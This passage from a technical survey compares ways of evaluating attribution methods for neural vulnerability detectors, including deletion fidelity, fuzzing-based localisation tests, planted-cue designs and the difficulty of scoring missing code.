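Here xᵢ is one of T functions, xᵢ* is the same function without its top k parts, and f is the predicted probability of a vulnerability. With the invented figures for `set_name` and k = 1, a method that ranks the null check first has a fidelity of 0.50, and a method that ranks the `strcpy` call first has 0.05. Fidelity comes closest to measuring what drives a prediction, but it favours methods that also work by deletion. At k = 1, no method can score higher than occlusion, because occlusion picks its top statement by the same measure. Fidelity also shares deletion's problems with unnatural inputs and redundant statements.

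One test keeps only the highest-scoring parts of a program and checks whether the detector's prediction stays the same. This test can be too easy to pass. On the BigVul dataset, Cheng and colleagues found that randomly chosen graph nodes did well, because masking nodes at random hardly changed the detectors' output.

Four other properties are common in comparisons:

- Sparsity is the share of statements with scores near zero. A short list is easier to read, but a method that highlights one random line is perfectly sparse.
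- Stability is the agreement between repeated runs of a method on the same input. Methods that involve random sampling may fail, while a plain gradient gives the same answer every time, right or wrong.
- Robustness is the agreement between the scores before and after a small edit. If a detector relies on variable names, a faithful explanation should change when somebody renames the variables, so low robustness isn't always the method's fault.
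- Agreement with ground-truth lines is the share of vulnerable statements that an explanation includes, or a weighted version such as Detection Alignment. It depends on the detector, the explanation method and the labels all at once.

### Which method wins depends on the test

Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, compared nine general explanation methods and three designed for graphs. They tested the methods on Devign, ReVeal and a detector for Java code. For the deletion test, they removed between 1% and 75% of the highest-ranked nodes and calculated the area under the curve of lost performance, so a larger area is better. In the table, CAM weights the features in the network's last layer by their connection to the output, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

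| Method | Devign | ReVeal | Java detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

A different general method came first on each detector. On ReVeal, 11 of the 12 methods did worse than random scores. The Devign results deserve little weight because that detector was only 56% accurate, so there was not much to explain.

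The results were different for robustness, which the researchers measured by randomly dropping edges from each graph and comparing the top tenth of nodes before and after. On ReVeal, seven general methods all scored 0.71, compared with 0.07 for random scores. All seven also highlighted the same kinds of node in vulnerable and safe functions. According to Ganz and colleagues, methods with this pattern put most of their weight on the root of the syntax tree, which represents the whole function. That would explain the robustness, since dropping edges never removes the root. But removing the root nodes lowered ReVeal's accuracy by only 5%, so the explanations were consistent without being informative.

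Ganz and colleagues also rated a method higher if it highlighted different kinds of node in vulnerable and safe code. Random scores did best by this criterion on two of the three detectors, so it doesn't seem to measure the quality of an explanation. They recommended GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating vulnerabilities, mainly because these give sparser explanations and highlight more meaningful edges, even though general methods did best on the deletion test.

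Two years later, Ganz, Rall and colleagues, in *Hunting for Truth*, replaced these criteria with evidence from running the programs. They used a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs until it crashes. The procedure has three steps:

1. The explanation method selects ten lines in each vulnerable function.
2. A directed fuzzer spends an hour generating inputs that steer execution towards those lines.
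3. A debugger replays each crash and records which of the selected lines ran and how far they were from the crash.

The programs were 142 vulnerable versions of Libxml2, Libming and Giflib, none of which was in the training data. LineVul and VulDeeLocator, a detector that works on slices of code, produced their own explanations.

| Source of the lines | Selected lines that ran before a crash | Average distance to the crash |
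|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 s |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 s |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.5% | 0.094 s |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 s |
| LineVul | 10.0% | 0.084 s |
| GradCAM | 9.3% | 0.097 s |
| Random lines in vulnerable functions | 8.2% | 0.124 s |

The researchers conclude that graph-specific methods explain graph detectors best, contrary to their 2021 deletion results. The reversal is only partial, since the earlier paper had already recommended those methods for locating flaws. It also depends mostly on GNNExplainer, because PGExplainer, which is also graph-specific, did worse than SmoothGrad on both measures. Even GNNExplainer mostly selected lines that didn't run on the way to a crash.

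Lines that SmoothGrad chose using the Devign detector also helped the fuzzer reproduce known vulnerabilities. It reproduced six of them 1.9 to 4.9 times as fast as a fuzzer without targets. It reproduced a seventh in three and a half hours, while the other fuzzer had not done so in 24 hours. However, any lines in the right function might have helped. A fairer comparison would have given the other fuzzer random lines from the same functions as targets.

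### High fidelity with poor localisation

Cheng and colleagues measured both fidelity and localisation for ten explanation methods on seven detectors. They used only vulnerable functions that the detectors had caught. The next table gives their results for LIME's top seven tokens on the three detectors that read token sequences. Coverage is the share of tokens in the fixing statements that the explanation included. Its ceiling is below 100% because the fixing statements often contain more than seven tokens.

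| Detector and data | Fidelity: LIME / random | Coverage: LIME / random / ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| TokenLSTM, SARD | 0.65 / 0.10 | 17% / 11% / 85% |
| SySeVR, SARD | 0.86 / 0.13 | 21% / 15% / 86% |
| VulDeePecker, SARD | 0.65 / 0.12 | 23% / 18% / 83% |
| TokenLSTM, BigVul | 0.16 / 0.01 | 7% / 5% / 30% |
| SySeVR, BigVul | 0.22 / 0.01 | 3% / 3% / 28% |
| VulDeePecker, BigVul | 0.39 / 0.01 | 3% / 3% / 23% |

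On SARD, masking seven tokens chosen by LIME lowered SySeVR's predicted probability by 0.86 on average, so those tokens clearly mattered to the detector. Yet LIME covered the fixing statements only slightly better than chance, and on BigVul it did no better than chance for two of the three detectors.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors. This would be right if the explanations were meant only to find flaws. But if the detectors rely on something other than those flaws, a good explanation should have high fidelity and low coverage. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't rigorously test whether the explanations describe the models accurately.

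They also made 100 random edits to each function, masking one to three tokens or nodes at a time. Of the edits that changed the label, between 43% and 90%, depending on the detector, touched neither a triggering nor a fixing statement. A detector that gave equal weight to every line would produce similar figures. In a 20-line function with three relevant lines, a random choice of one line misses all three 85% of the time, and a random choice of three lines misses them 60% of the time.

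### Is the model or the method at fault?

Ganz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a classifier that separates pictures of boats from pictures of cars. If the classifier has learned to detect water, a faithful explanation highlights the water. A test that checks whether the explanation highlights the boat would mark that explanation wrong, although the classifier is at fault.

If a detector flags `set_name` because of the null check, an accurate attribution method will miss the `strcpy` call. Finding the call doesn't show that a method is accurate either, since a rule that highlights every library call would find it without using the detector.

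*Hunting for Truth* compares two explanation methods, SmoothGrad and GNNExplainer, on a real bug in Libxml2. The function `xmlStrncat` appends text to a string. It calls `xmlStrlen` to count the characters already there, enlarges the memory and copies the new text with `memcpy`. If the string is extremely long, the counter in `xmlStrlen` overflows and the function returns a negative length, so the program reserves too little memory and `memcpy` writes past its end. The detector ReVeal flagged this code as vulnerable. SmoothGrad highlighted the line that increments the counter and the line that returns it, and ReVeal no longer predicted "vulnerable" once the researchers removed them. GNNExplainer highlighted the line that enlarges the memory, but removing it did not change the prediction.

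Ganz and colleagues prefer GNNExplainer's answer because its line is closer to the crash. But based on the deletion evidence, SmoothGrad better described what ReVeal relied on. It may also have come closer to the cause, since the overflow happens at the increment. Distance to a crash measures how quickly a developer could get from the highlighted line to the symptom, which in this case is in another function.

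Changing the detector while keeping the explanation method fixed helps separate their effects. Cheng and colleagues retrained ReVeal on SARD pairs in which the vulnerable and repaired versions had the same number of lines and differed mainly in the fixing statements. With seven nodes, GradCAM's coverage of those statements rose from 40% to 68%, and DeepLift's and GNN-LRP's both rose from 73% to 80%. GradCAM hadn't changed, so part of its earlier failure must have come from what ReVeal had learned. Coverage did not improve for the two mask-based methods, staying at about 57% for GNNExplainer and falling from 65% to 50% for PGExplainer.

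Directly masking the fixing statements lowered ReVeal's predicted probability by 0.18 before retraining and 0.15 after it, while masking the triggering statements lowered it by 0.09 before and 0.04 after. The fixing statements became more important relative to the triggering ones, but their absolute effect did not grow.

Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Coca*, changed both the detector and the explainer. To make the detector less sensitive to harmless edits, they first generated variants of each function that behave the same, for example by renaming variables, replacing `for` loops with `while` loops or swapping independent statements. They then trained the detector to give each function and its variants similar vectors. Their explainer looks for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction on its own and whose removal reverses it, combining the aims of a sufficient set and a counterfactual.

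The test used 10,000 correctly detected functions from D2A, which has annotated paths leading to each reported error. The figures below are for ReVeal and give the average intersection over union of the statements in the explanation and the annotated statements.

| | Delta debugging | Coca's explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ReVeal | 28.9% | 34.4% |
| Hardened ReVeal | 36.3% | 45.0% |

Hardening added 7 points with one explainer and 11 with the other, and the better explainer added 5 points with one detector and 9 with the other. Both the model and the method therefore limited the original result. Hardening may have helped because ReVeal came to rely more on the path to the error, or because its predictions became more sensible on the incomplete fragments that explainers test. The labels are also in dispute. Cao and colleagues consider D2A's annotations more reliable than lines from security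 fixes, but Cheng and colleagues excluded D2A because an audit found more than two-thirds of its samples mislabelled.

### Planting a cue with a known effect

A cleaner design tests attribution methods against a known answer. Suppose a researcher inserts the same unused declaration, `int cfg_k = 0;`, into every vulnerable training function and no safe one, and trains a detector. Before using any attribution method, the researcher adds the line to safe test functions and removes it from vulnerable ones. If adding it raises p from 0.10 to 0.90, the line drives the prediction, and a faithful method must rank it near the top. A method that ranks `strcpy` first fails this test, even though it would pass a localisation test.

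The design needs a second detector as a control, trained on data where half the examples in each class contain the declaration. The declaration then doesn't help predict the class, so it should have almost no effect on p and its score should be close to zero. A method that highlights it for both detectors is responding to the unusual line itself, not to what the detectors learned. A method that passes both tests could still fail on ordinary detectors, which probably combine many weak cues rather than relying on a single strong one.

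Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran a related test on film reviews rather than code. They used a sparse autoencoder to convert the internal activations of GPT-2 Small, a language model about the size of CodeBERT, into a set of features, few of which are active at once. They trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and scored each feature's contribution with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Then they changed the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

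With the nonlinear classifier, the three attribution methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. No method predicted the direction of the effects better than chance. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right, probably because they share assumptions about the model.

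Some of the disagreement in this test may come from comparing two different outputs, because the scores explained the small classifier while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of words. Features inside a language model are also very different from statements in a program. An equivalent test on a detector would use the same output, p, for both the scores and the measurements.

In a second experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited the reviews themselves and tested whether the methods could identify the changed features. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word expressing the opinion, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The methods were much better at detecting the influence of added text than of deleted text.

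### The check that isn't there

The length check missing from `set_name` can't receive a score, even with a perfect detector and a perfect attribution method. Consider a toy detector that outputs 1 if a function contains an unbounded copy with no length check before it, and 0 otherwise. Occlusion then gives these scores:

| Version of `set_name` | Output | Score of the copy | Score of the check |
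|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 1 | 1 | no such statement |
| With the check before the copy | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the original version, the `strcpy` call gets the entire score. A developer might conclude that the call must be removed, although adding the check would be enough. The check gets a score only in the repaired version, where removing it raises the output from 0 to 1. The same is true with Shapley values, which are 1 for the call in the original version, and 1/2 for the call and −1/2 for the check in the repaired version.

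To measure the effect of missing code, one therefore has to add it and compare the two versions. With a real detector, the comparison needs a control, because the added tokens may affect p for reasons unrelated to safety. One good control puts the same check after the copy. It contains the same tokens and makes the function just as long, but the overflow has already happened by the time it runs. With invented probabilities, the result might be:

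| Version | p |
|---|---|
| As written | 0.90 |
| Check before the copy | 0.35 |
| Same check after the copy | 0.40 |

Adding the missing length check lowers p from 0.90 to 0.35, but adding it too late to help still lowers p to 0.40. Only 0.05 of the fall depends on where the check is, so the fall doesn't prove that the detector had identified the missing check. This detector mostly responds to the presence of a length comparison.

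If p doesn't fall at all, the detector may not recognise that repair. Cheng and colleagues took 100 correctly detected vulnerable functions for each of six kinds of weakness in SARD and repaired them in ways that differed from the dataset's own repairs. One function copies 99 bytes out of a buffer that holds only 50. SARD's repair enlarges the buffer, while one of the new repairs copies only 50 bytes. The seven detectors classified 10% to 32% of the newly repaired functions as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for SARD's repairs. A test for missing code should therefore try several repairs. For `set_name`, one could also replace `strcpy` with a function that limits how many bytes it copies.

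### Order and code outside the function

The misplaced check also shows a more general limit, which is that scores for individual statements don't capture the order of the statements. A function that reads from memory and then frees it can be safe, while one that frees the memory first and then reads from it is not, though both contain the same two statements. An accurate method might give both statements high scores in each version. Shapley values average over the orders in which statements are added to the input, which are unrelated to the order in which the program runs them. Finding out whether a detector responds to order requires swapping the statements and comparing the predictions.

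Other causes are outside the code that the detector receives. Ganz (2023) points out in *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning* that a detector that works on single functions may never find flaws that span several modules. The maintainers repaired `xmlStrncat` by adding a check for a negative length. They could instead have changed the return type of `xmlStrlen`, which would have left the text of `xmlStrncat` unchanged. A detector that received only `xmlStrncat` would then have to make the same prediction before and after the repair, and any deterministic attribution method would give the same scores.

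The training data also contains functions whose safety depends on the caller. One SARD function copies 100 bytes into a buffer supplied by its caller, and it appears in the dataset as both vulnerable and safe. Cheng and colleagues labelled all functions with conflicting labels vulnerable. A detector trained on that label can learn to associate the copy with vulnerability, but neither its prediction nor any statement's score can reflect the size of the caller's buffer.

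### Averages that cancel out

Ranking constructs by their average score adds a further problem, because the same construct can raise the prediction in some functions and lower it in others. Suppose null checks raise p by 0.30 in half of a dataset's functions and lower it by 0.30 in the other half. Their average signed score is zero, the same as for a construct the detector ignores. Their average absolute score is 0.30, which shows that null checks affect p but not whether they raise or lower it.

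Xie and Al-Moubayed found a loss of this kind in a study of film reviews. For individual reviews, they compared the direction of each active feature's measured effect with two SHAP scores, one calculated for that review and one averaged over 2,000 reviews. With the nonlinear classifier, the correlation was −0.44 for the averaged scores, which tended to give the wrong direction, and 0.09 for the individual scores, which only weakly indicated the right one. The averaged scores did better on the size of the effects, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.08 for the individual scores.

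An average can thus help identify features that tend to matter but still mislead about their effect in a particular case. If the same holds for detectors, a ranking that puts conditionals first may be right about the dataset but give the wrong sign for the null check in `set_name`. A study could guard against this by reporting each construct's average absolute effect and the share of functions in which it raised p.
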